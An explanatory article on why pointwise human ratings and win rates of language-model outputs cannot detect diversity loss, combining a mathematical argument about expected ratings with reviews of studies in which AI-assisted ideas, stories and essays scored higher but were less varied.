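# Why pointwise human quality ratings cannot detect diversity loss

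## What is a pointwise rating, and what is diversity loss?

A pointwise rating is a score that a person gives to one output of a language model, judged by itself. To compare models, researchers and developers ask people to score outputs from each model one at a time, then average the scores. Diversity loss occurs when a model gives fewer distinct good answers to the same prompt. Researchers call severe cases mode collapse. A model that repeats one good answer can get the same average score as a model that gives many different good answers. Developers also use human judgements of single outputs to train models, so this limitation affects training as well as evaluation.

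### Output distributions and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability of stopping after the last one. The output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of all the answers the model could produce. Each reply that a user sees is a single draw from this distribution, and one draw is not enough to tell how the probability is spread across answers.

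For very short answers, researchers can compute the output distribution instead of estimating it from samples. Ansari (2026) did this in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* for 18 lines of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Ansari prompted the models for a random integer and added up the probabilities of the usual ways of writing each number. Stories and essays have too many possible wordings to list, so researchers have to estimate their distribution from a sample of outputs.

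Temperature is a setting that reshapes the token probabilities before each draw. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 makes them about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 makes them about 0.67 and 0.33. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the range of outputs users see without changing the model. Raising it widens that range only if the alternatives have some probability to begin with.

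### Quality, diversity and the ten-answer example

The quality of an output, such as whether a summary is accurate or a joke is funny, doesn't depend on what else the model might have written. Diversity is a property of the model's output distribution for one prompt, so a single output can't have it.

Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, all equally good, and raters give each one 4.5 out of 5. Model A gives each answer with probability 0.1, while model B always gives the same one. Ten requests to model A will produce between six and seven different answers on average, since some repeat by chance, while ten requests to model B will produce one answer ten times. Total variation distance measures the difference between the two models' distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome, so it is 0 if they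 are identical and 1 if they share no outcome. Between model A and model B it is 0.9, the largest possible distance from a uniform distribution over ten answers.

Some real models come close to model B. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random integer between 1 and 10. It answered 7 in 97% of 200 calls at temperature 1. Every integer in that range is an equally good answer, so a rater who saw a single reply would have no reason to mark it down.

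Ansari's comparison of models before and after instruction training supports the same conclusion. In all 15 usable pairs, the instruction-tuned model was further from an even spread than its base model, the version trained only to predict text. When Google's Gemma 3 4B chose among 30 integers, its total variation distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966 (the maximum is 0.967), and the tuned model put almost all its probability on 17. The smallest change was in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260. Ansari had to prompt the base models with worked examples and the tuned ones in a chat format, so part of the difference may come from the prompts. Picking random numbers is also an unusually pure case, so these results do not establish how models behave when they write stories.

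Raising the temperature helps little once a distribution has narrowed this far. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the most probable token was more than a million times as probable as the second. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the provider's maximum was 2. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of random numbers and baby names, found that untuned models needed a temperature above 10 to match the spread of models trained to vary their answers.

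Outside such toy prompts, someone has to decide what counts as a different answer. Varied wording is a poor guide, because a model can write much the same story in many different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of models through successive training stages. In one line of these models, a measure of varied word sequences in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) adopted a stricter standard, treating two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other.

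Varied answers also have to be good ones. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, point out that a model writing random words gets a perfect score on Self-BLEU, a common diversity metric that measures how much the word sequences in outputs overlap. Some of the variety that training removes is mistakes, which few users will miss. When Karouzos and colleagues discarded the incorrect outputs, 83% of the measured fall in diversity remained on a set of instruction-following tasks, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise its finding, models trained on preferences vary less in vocabulary and syntax but retain more diversity among high-quality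 outputs. So whether a model has lost diversity can depend on which outputs a researcher counts.

Deciding how much diversity a model should have requires a reference distribution, which is the distribution of answers a researcher compares the model with. It usually consists of answers written by people. For a random integer, the uniform distribution is the obvious choice, but *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* raises the harder case of baby names. A model could reasonably give every name the same probability or match how often parents choose each name, and these are very different distributions.

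### Diversity within a prompt and variety across prompts

A model can give very different answers to different prompts and still give only one answer to each. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separate the two with a pair of definitions. They take N prompts and draw K outputs for each. If D is any measure of how varied a set of texts is, and Oᵢ is the set of outputs for prompt i, then:

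- per-input diversity = (1/N) × the sum of D(Oᵢ) over all prompts;
- across-input diversity = D applied to one pooled set, which holds the first output for each prompt.

The study used 500 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt. A version of model B that had one fixed answer for each prompt would have zero per-input diversity. Its across-input diversity could still be high, and an evaluator who read one reply to each prompt would see 500 different texts. Diversity loss, as defined above, refers to a loss of per-input diversity.

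The two measures also diverge in practice. In a summarisation task, Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences sharply reduced per-input diversity on two of their three metrics, while the difference across inputs was much smaller. *ORPO* (2024) introduces a different method of preference training, which gave the small model Phi-2 less varied answers to each prompt but more varied answers across prompts than a rival method did. The paper infers that the answers had become more specific to the instruction, which most users would welcome.

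### How people rate outputs

The most common format is a numbered scale, often called a Likert scale. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes the usual practice as a rating from 1 to k, where k is most often 5. In summarisation, for example, an annotator reads the source document and one summary, then scores that summary for qualities such as fluency and factual consistency. According to *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), annotators typically do this without explicitly comparing the summary to others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count of 147 studies that had people rate generated text, of which 82 (56%) used Likert scales.

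The main alternative to a pointwise rating is a pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two outputs to the same prompt, usually from two different models. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people preferred its output. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) notes that a scale gives absolute information about each item, while a comparison gives relative information. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* cites machine translation research from 2007 in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they scored outputs than when they ranked them.

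Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both formats to build and test InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Their contractors scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7. To produce training data, the contractors also ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (6 pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). A contractor who saw several responses at once could have noticed that they were alike, but had no way to record this in a ranking, which only captures order of preference.

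Le Bronnec and colleagues conclude that standard human evaluation does not assess diversity, because people rate texts individually or in pairs. Most automated testing has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single or best output.

### How human preferences enter training

A base model continues text, so developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. The standard example is the InstructGPT recipe, which has three steps.

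1. Supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. People compare outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes one prompt and one response and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
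3. Reinforcement learning. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores.

The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers ask for comparisons in the second step because people are inconsistent when they assign numerical rewards directly, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Turning the comparisons back into numbers takes a little mathematics. If a person preferred response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x, training minimises

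−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would prefer the first response. So although the data come from comparisons, the finished reward model gives what amounts to a pointwise rating. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a term that charges the model for moving away from the distribution it had before reinforcement learning.

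RLHF is one kind of preference-based training. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses without building a separate reward model. Many recent models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

Human preferences are only one possible cause of diversity loss, and pointwise ratings cannot detect the loss whatever its cause. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety of meaning two lines of Olmo 3 models lost at each training stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's diversity. The line trained to reason step by step lost 62% at supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used, and another 4% at DPO, which left it with 34%. The general instruction-following line lost 38% at fine-tuning and 23% at DPO, which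 left it with 38%.

### When diversity matters

For many prompts, model B's behaviour is what the user wants. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) contrasts "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which has one correct answer, so that variation can only add errors, with "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has many. In a mathematics problem, the final answer should stay the same, but the method may usefully vary. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues more generally that whether variation is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task. The same variation that helps in brainstorming amounts to hallucination in a factual reply.

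A large share of what people ask for is open-ended. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, 45.6% asked for generated text and another 11.2% for brainstorming, while classification and question answering together made up about 18%. These figures predate ChatGPT, and use may differ today.

In fiction, quality can rise while diversity falls. The final Olmo 3 models in both lines wrote stories that beat the base model's in more than 97% of pairwise comparisons judged by a language model. But over 16 attempts at the same prompt, the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A reader who wants one story is better off, but a teacher who gives the same prompt to a class of thirty is not.

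Simulated populations depend on diversity even more directly. Some researchers replace survey respondents with language models, describing a different person in each call and treating the replies as a sample of opinion. Jang and colleagues asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times and got an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. This alone is not a serious fault, since a real person would mostly repeat themselves too. But the answers pooled over 100 simulated people were at a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. The distance fell to 0.22 when the researchers instead asked the model, in one call, to state what share of the population would choose each option.

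The last case is repeated sampling, where diversity matters even though there may be only one correct answer. Developers often have a model attempt a hard problem many times, then keep any attempt that passes a check. Sixteen identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares a base model with the same model during reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The trained model eventually solved fewer of them. Its attempts had also become less varied on questions it had never solved, where trying something else would have been most useful.

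These losses are all hard to see in ordinary use. According to the overview page *Generative AI mode collapse*, the problem persists partly because training on preferences often makes the default output much better, while the lost variety shows up only across a large body of outputs.

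## Why can a model that repeats its best answer score perfectly?

A model's average rating depends on how good its answers are and how often it gives each one, but not on how many different answers it gives. The highest possible average is the rating of the best answer, and a model reaches it by giving that answer every time.

### The average rating is linear

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a prompt, and let q(y) be the average score that raters would give y when they judge it by itself. The model's expected rating is

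R(p) = Σ p(y) q(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. This is a weighted average of the q(y), so it can't be higher than the largest of them. A model that puts all its probability on the top-rated answer gets exactly that value. A model that gives several answers can equal it only if all of them tie for the top rating.

The formula is linear in p, so if a model picks at random between two others, its expected rating is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it uses each. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this linearity for a model choosing its next token, where each token has a fixed score, and proves that always choosing one token can achieve the maximum expected score. The paper uses these results to explain why models lose variety when developers train them on such a score without any other constraint.

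Two common measures of diversity are entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), and one minus the collision probability. The collision probability, Σ p(y)², is the chance that two independent outputs to the same prompt are the same answer. Both measures are zero for a model with a single answer and positive for any other model. Both are also concave, so a mixture of two models is at least as diverse as the two are on average. Suppose one model always gives answer 1 and another always gives answer 2. Each has zero diversity, but a model that chooses between those answers with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit and a collision probability of 0.5. Its rating, however, is the average of the other two models' ratings.

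Asking raters a different question doesn't solve this problem. For the average score to measure diversity, every model that gives only one answer would have to average 0. A model that repeats y averages q(y), the score for that answer, so q(y) would have to be 0 for every answer. But then every other model would average 0 too. Asking raters to score originality also fails, because a model that repeats its most original answer would get the highest average.

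This argument assumes that q(y) is a fixed number for each answer, which holds as long as raters know nothing about the model's other outputs.

### The ten-answer example in numbers

In the earlier ten-answer example, model A, which gives every answer equally often, and model B, which always gives the same one, both average 4.5. Now suppose raters score the answer model B repeats slightly higher, at 4.6. The table adds a model halfway between the two.

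| Model | Average if all answers get 4.5 | Average if one answer gets 4.6 | Entropy | 1 − collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: each answer 10% of the time | 4.5 | 4.51 | 3.32 bits | 0.90 |
| Favourite answer 50%, the other nine share the rest | 4.5 | 4.55 | 2.58 bits | 0.72 |
| B: favourite answer every time | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0 bits | 0 |

When all the answers are rated equally, the average rating stays the same however narrow the distribution becomes. If one answer is even slightly better, the average rises as the model repeats that answer more often, so a model that gives only that answer scores highest. Model B scores 0.09 points higher than model A, and its rating doesn't reflect the nine good answers it has lost.

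*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a case in which people like two responses almost equally and strongly dislike a third. A model that reflected those preferences might give the first two about equally often and avoid the third. A model that maximises its expected score always gives the slightly better of the first two and never gives the other.

Repetition doesn't always raise a rating. If model B repeated an answer that raters scored 4.4, it would average 4.4 and score below model A. An evaluator would correctly conclude from the lower score that model B's outputs were worse, but couldn't tell that they were all the same.

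### A judge who knows only which answers are acceptable

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang reach the same conclusion from a different task in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019). A judge reads one text and guesses whether it came from a model or from the reference distribution, which is usually human writing. Half the texts come from each source, so an error rate of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance at telling the model from the reference.

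Suppose that people's answers are spread evenly over a set S of acceptable answers, and that the judge knows S but nothing about the model. A sensible judge then guesses "person" whenever the text is in S. A perfect model spreads its answers over S exactly as people do, so the judge guesses "person" every time. The judge is right about all the human texts and wrong about all the model's texts, so the error is 0.5. If a model instead returns the same member of S every time, the judge still guesses "person" every time, and the error is still 0.5.

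In the ten-answer example, a judge who knew that model B always gives answer 1 would guess "model" on seeing answer 1 and "person" on seeing anything else. This judge would be wrong only about human texts that gave answer 1, which are a tenth of the human half, or 5% of all texts. A judge who doesn't know which answer the model repeats has an error of 50%, and greater skill at reading texts can't close the gap, because the missing information is about the model. Guessing which answer the model repeats doesn't help on average either. A judge who guesses correctly has an error of 5%, but one who guesses wrong has an error of 55%, and over ten equally likely answers this averages 50%.

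Hashimoto and colleagues mention two ways to give the judge this information. One is to show several of the model's outputs at once, which they consider expensive. The other is to use the probabilities the model assigns to texts, which is the basis of their HUSE test.

Le Bronnec and colleagues use two measures from image generation, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that fall within the range of the reference distribution. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that falls within the range of the model's outputs. Model A scores 1 on both, while model B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. A judge who knows only S can estimate precision by marking each output as acceptable or not, but can't estimate recall from those marks because it depends on the answers that the model never produces.

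### Win rates and leaderboards

Pairwise comparisons between models have the same limit. For a fixed opponent, let w(y) be the chance that a person prefers y to a random output from that opponent. The model's win rate is then Σ p(y) w(y), which has the same form as the expected rating. So a model that only gives an answer with the highest w(y) achieves the highest possible win rate against that opponent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference between two models this way, as an average over pairs of outputs, one drawn from each model.

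If people have no preference among the ten answers, models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other. Suppose instead that people prefer the 4.6 answer to each of the others 55% of the time. A model that always gives it will beat model A in 54.5% of comparisons. (Model A gives the same answer a tenth of the time, when the chance is 50%, and a different one the rest of the time, when it is 55%.)

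Public leaderboards often rely on win rates. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. According to its September 2026 help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt, sees one response from each of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then samples new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes feed a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one score and, like the reward models described earlier, turns score differences into chances of winning. If the opponents' scores are held fixed, a model's score rises with its share of wins, so a model with one fixed answer per prompt can reach the highest score available.

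A voter would see two independent outputs from one model side by side only if Arena matched the model against itself. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this happened very rarely, when the site briefly served the same model from two sources. Arena has filtered out these battles since October 2025. Even if included, they would have revealed little about diversity, because a tie between identical replies looks the same in the data as a tie between different replies of equal quality.

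Arena corrects its scores for some biases. In May 2026 it began to adjust one class of votes for a tendency to favour the response on the left, and for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. These corrections are possible because each battle's record includes the position of each response and the organisation that made each model. But the record contains only one reply per model, so it can't be used to work out how often that model would have given the same reply again.

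In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern goes further, arguing that existing benchmarks score outputs in isolation and so don't penalise mode collapse, and that competition on Chatbot Arena drives models down to the lowest common denominator. The mathematics supports the first claim, but the second is empirical, because the pressure towards repetition depends on how strongly voters prefer one kind of answer and how hard developers optimise for votes.

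### When a mixture of answers is the best strategy

Pairwise comparisons are an exception, because a model that mixes its answers can do better than any single-answer model if people's preferences form a cycle and the opponent can adapt.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the cycle with the Condorcet paradox, a standard example from voting theory. A third of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3. Another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If a model always repeats one answer, an opponent can choose another that beats it two times out of three. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons, whatever the opponent does. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) calls a model a von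 Neumann winner if no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

The opponent has to be able to adapt, because the earlier result still holds against a fixed one. If the opponent always gives answer 1, the best response is to always give answer 3. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a training method in which a model's outputs compete against those of another model that can adapt, and training aims for an equilibrium between the two. A leaderboard that gives each model one score can't represent a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) evaluates agents by looking for an equilibrium, which can be a probability distribution over several winners.

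A mixture of answers isn't always best when preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote. The model that no opponent can beat repeats the fourth answer. They prove that, without exact ties, a single-answer equilibrium exists only when one answer beats every other by a majority, and that it is then the only equilibrium.

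Cyclic preferences can make variety useful for winning, but a comparison still gives no credit for offering ten equally good answers. In the ten-answer example, if people are indifferent among all ten, models A and B are both unbeatable, so the comparison doesn't favour A. If 55% of people prefer the 4.6 answer to each of the others, only a model that always repeats that answer is unbeatable.

It isn't clear how often such cycles arise in practice. In a simulation with three answers, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the possible divisions of people among the six rankings produced a cycle. They also prove that the chance that any answer beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes each person draws a ranking at random from a particular family of distributions. Real preferences may be more orderly, especially if some answers are plainly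 better than others.

### Would more data help?

More raters would make the estimate of each q(y) more accurate, but the evaluation would still measure the same weighted average. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its leaderboard policy, requires at least 1,000 votes and a stable rating before it lists a model. A stable rating is close to its expected value, but that expected value doesn't reflect diversity. Extra raters can even make the result more misleading. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between model A's 4.51 and model B's 4.6 is within the usual margin of error until each model has about 950 ratings. With many more ratings, the difference would be statistically significant, and the model with one answer would appear to be better.

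Adding prompts doesn't help detect diversity loss if raters still see only one output for each. The overall score is then an average of linear formulas, one per prompt, so a model can maximise it by repeating its best answer to each. Evaluators rarely see the same prompt twice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of 128,287 head-to-head comparisons, notes that arena prompts are "almost never reused across pairs" of models.

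Testing a model on a wide range of prompts can reveal that it gives the same reply to everything, but not that it has a single fixed answer to each prompt. Hashimoto and colleagues raise this objection to a metric that other researchers had proposed to catch models that keep answering "I don't know". The metric counts distinct word sequences across prompts.

The spread of the scores doesn't reliably reveal repetition either, because it measures variation in quality. If all ten answers have the same average rating and divide raters in the same way, models A and B will produce identical distributions of scores. A model that alternates between an answer rated 5 and another rated 4 will have a wider spread of average ratings than model A, even though it has only two answers. A sudden fall in spread after training might be a reason to look for repetition, since repeating one answer could make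 ratings more uniform, but the spread would also fall if the model had stopped making mistakes.

A model that always gives the top-rated answer also gets the maximum score when people rate several outputs separately and only the highest rating counts. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the corresponding training objective, best-of-n, which counts the best of n attempts, among those that always have an optimal solution with no randomness and so can't guarantee diversity.

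Variety can raise the score if tastes differ and the same person reads all the outputs. Suppose half of raters give answer 1 a score of 5 and answer 2 a score of 4, while the other half do the reverse. A model that repeats either answer averages 4.5. But if a model picks between the answers by coin toss, and each rater sees two of its outputs and only the higher score counts, the average rises to 4.75.

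Something similar happens when a rater meets repeats during a session. Suppose a rater scores a series of outputs from one model to the same prompt, and takes off one point whenever an output matches the one before. After the first output, the expected score is

R(p) − Σ p(y)²,

so model A averages 4.4 and model B averages 3.5. This does detect the loss. It works because the score no longer depends on one answer alone, and the second term is the collision probability, which involves two outputs. The form may still ask about one output at a time, but the rater is now judging several together.

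Pointwise ratings can penalize repetition by accident only if a rater sees the same model answer the same prompt more than once, remembers the earlier answer and treats repetition as a fault. This can't happen in a study that collects one output per prompt. It can happen to a limited extent on Arena, where the same two models stay in the chat until the user votes. Someone who asks for a second poem and gets nearly the same one can hold that against the model. But the model generates the second poem from a context that includes the first, so the two aren't independent samples. The model might avoid repeating itself within a chat and still give every new user the same first poem.

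## Has rating outputs one at a time misled studies of real outputs?

In at least two sets of experiments, judges gave higher ratings to ideas or stories that people had produced with a language model's help, but as a pool, that work was less varied than work produced without a model. The ratings weren't wrong about the individual pieces, but they would mislead anyone who used them to decide how a whole group should work. This is because the average of single ratings can rise while the range of answers shrinks, as the linearity argument predicts.

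### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

The best-documented case starts with Lee and Chung's *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (2024). They asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects and find new uses for household items. They randomly assigned participants to work with ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, or without it. Those without it either searched the web or had no help.

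Each participant submitted one idea, and outside judges rated it. The creativity score averaged ratings of originality (original, innovative, creative) and appropriateness (practical, effective, useful). According to Scimex's *Struggling with a creative task?*, the judges included three experts with at least five years' experience in areas such as product management and consulting. Ideas produced with ChatGPT scored higher on average than those from either other group.

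Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original code on the original data and got the same results, with effects ranging from a Cohen's d of 0.32 to 1.88. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random ChatGPT idea would outscore a random idea from the comparison group about 59% of the time at the low end and 91% at the high end. The rerun confirms the calculations but can't show that new participants would produce the same effect.

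In one experiment, Prochazka and colleagues also examined how much participants had contributed, using response time as a rough measure of effort. They found no significant correlation between response time and creativity among ChatGPT users (r = −0.079). Lee and Chung had earlier found that judges considered ChatGPT's ideas about equally creative whether or not people modified them. Both results suggest that the judges were mostly responding to what the model had written.

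### The same ideas as a pool

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. They accepted that ChatGPT had improved individual ideas, but they also compared the ideas with each other. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ChatGPT ideas were significantly less diverse than ideas produced by other methods, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. *New in Nature*, a summary from their research institute, the Mack Institute, reports that the comparisons covered five experiments, so they aren't 45 independent pieces of evidence.

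The difference was largest when participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without ChatGPT. An idea counted as unique if its concept didn't overlap with any other in the set. Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A judge reading one of those entries couldn't have known that eight other people had submitted the same name.

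The researchers measured similarity with a Google tool that assesses how closely texts are related in meaning. Such tools usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning. Researchers then compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Meincke and his co-authors found the same overall pattern with other similarity measures.

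Embeddings also respond to wording, which can exaggerate the difference between people and models. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give two fitness examples. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 because the phrasing differed. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. In their own data, the gap between people and a model was two to three times as large with embeddings as with a measure based on categories of meaning, although both measures ranked the groups in the same order. The size of the loss in Lee and Chung's data is therefore less certain than its direction, though the finding of nine identical names doesn't depend on a similarity measure.

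One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. The researchers suggest that the task was so constrained that ideas would have varied little even without ChatGPT. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and testing it would require experiments that vary how constrained the task is.

### Short stories

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured ratings and similarity in the same experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas.

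A separate group of 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales. Each evaluator read six stories, one at a time, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Because each evaluator read only two stories per topic, they had little chance of noticing that one group's stories resembled each other.

| Measure, compared with writing without AI | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
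|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here meant how suitable the story was for its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. The similarity score compares a story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The scores of all the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points on the 100-point scale, so the increases amount to about 11% and 9% of that range.

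An evaluator who had only the ratings would choose the group with five ideas, whose stories readers found more novel, and would not see that the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the model but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Higher ratings did not always come with less diversity, however, since the group offered five ideas had higher ratings than the group offered one and its stories were slightly less similar.

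The similarity score has the weaknesses of any embedding measure. It also pools stories on all three topics, so it doesn't isolate the variety of responses to one prompt. Stories by writers who could request AI ideas were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories written without AI, which suggests that the narrowing arose partly because writers stayed close to the ideas they were given.

Variety within a story is different from variety across a collection. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports another writing experiment, in which stories written without AI combined an average of 3.45 genres and those for which AI did the most creative work combined 4.07. But as AI did more of the creative work, the stories relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction. This shift isn't necessarily a loss of diversity, but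 a reader who saw only one of these stories could easily take its mix of genres as evidence that the whole collection was varied.

### Essays

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, separated the effect of using a model from the effect of using one trained on human feedback. They hired 38 experienced writers and collected 300 short argumentative essays, ten on each of ten topics under each of three conditions. Participants wrote alone, with GPT-3 (a base model) or with InstructGPT (a model trained on human feedback). When participants pressed a key, the model offered five continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. Participants accepted a continuation about 70% of the time, and the model wrote roughly a third of the final text in both assisted conditions.

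To compare the content, the researchers had another language model summarise each essay as a list of key points. They then grouped similar points and counted the distinct ones as a share of the total. At one threshold for treating two points as the same, the share was 94.1% for people writing alone, 92.7% with GPT-3 and 87.7% with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were significantly less diverse than both other sets at every threshold used. Essays written with GPT-3 weren't significantly more similar to each other than essays written alone.

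The narrowing came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied. Its five suggestions at a given point in an essay averaged 0.20 on a word-overlap measure of similarity, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. The text that people wrote themselves was about equally varied with either model. This suggests that the model's training is a likely source of the loss.

Ratings in this study didn't rise. As a quality check, the researchers scored one randomly chosen essay per topic from each condition, or ten essays per condition. Relevance averaged 4.30 for essays written alone, 4.15 with GPT-3 and 4.10 with InstructGPT. Scores for grammar and depth of discussion were similarly close, and the researchers found no significant differences. Such a small sample could have missed a modest difference in quality, but nothing in the scores indicated that the InstructGPT essays were less diverse. This result is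 closer to the version of the ten-answer example in which raters score every answer equally.

### What these experiments can say about models

All three experiments tested people using a model, so the pool reflects human choices as well as the model's output distribution. A writer can reject a suggestion or take a story in a new direction, which might hide some of the model's repetition. People can also add repetition. Meincke and his co-authors note that Lee and Chung's participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts. The same model might have produced more varied ideas from more varied prompts.

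Doshi and Hauser's design removes this source of doubt because their software sent GPT-4 the same fixed prompt for every writer on a given topic, so the ideas were repeated draws from one output distribution. The experiment therefore fits the definition of diversity loss more closely, but it is less like ordinary use, where people can reword a request or ask for something stranger. Doshi and Hauser acknowledge that their results may not extend to longer stories or to open-ended conversations with a model.

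The closest parallel without human co-writers is the Olmo 3 story result described earlier, but its judge was a language model, so it doesn't show how human raters would have responded.

The models in these experiments are also old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and InstructGPT all date from 2023 or earlier. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that Meincke and his co-authors found GPT-4's ideas more diverse than GPT-3.5's, though still far less diverse than people's. Deng and colleagues' 2026 results are evidence against newer models gradually closing that gap, as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 might suggest they would.

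### Better prompts can raise diversity above the human level

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, then repeated the procedure in 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They used a language model rather than embeddings to classify every idea by fitness area, psychological need and type of product, which gave 810 possible combinations. For example, a wearable device that makes cardio more fun and a running app that tracks progress would count as two different combinations.

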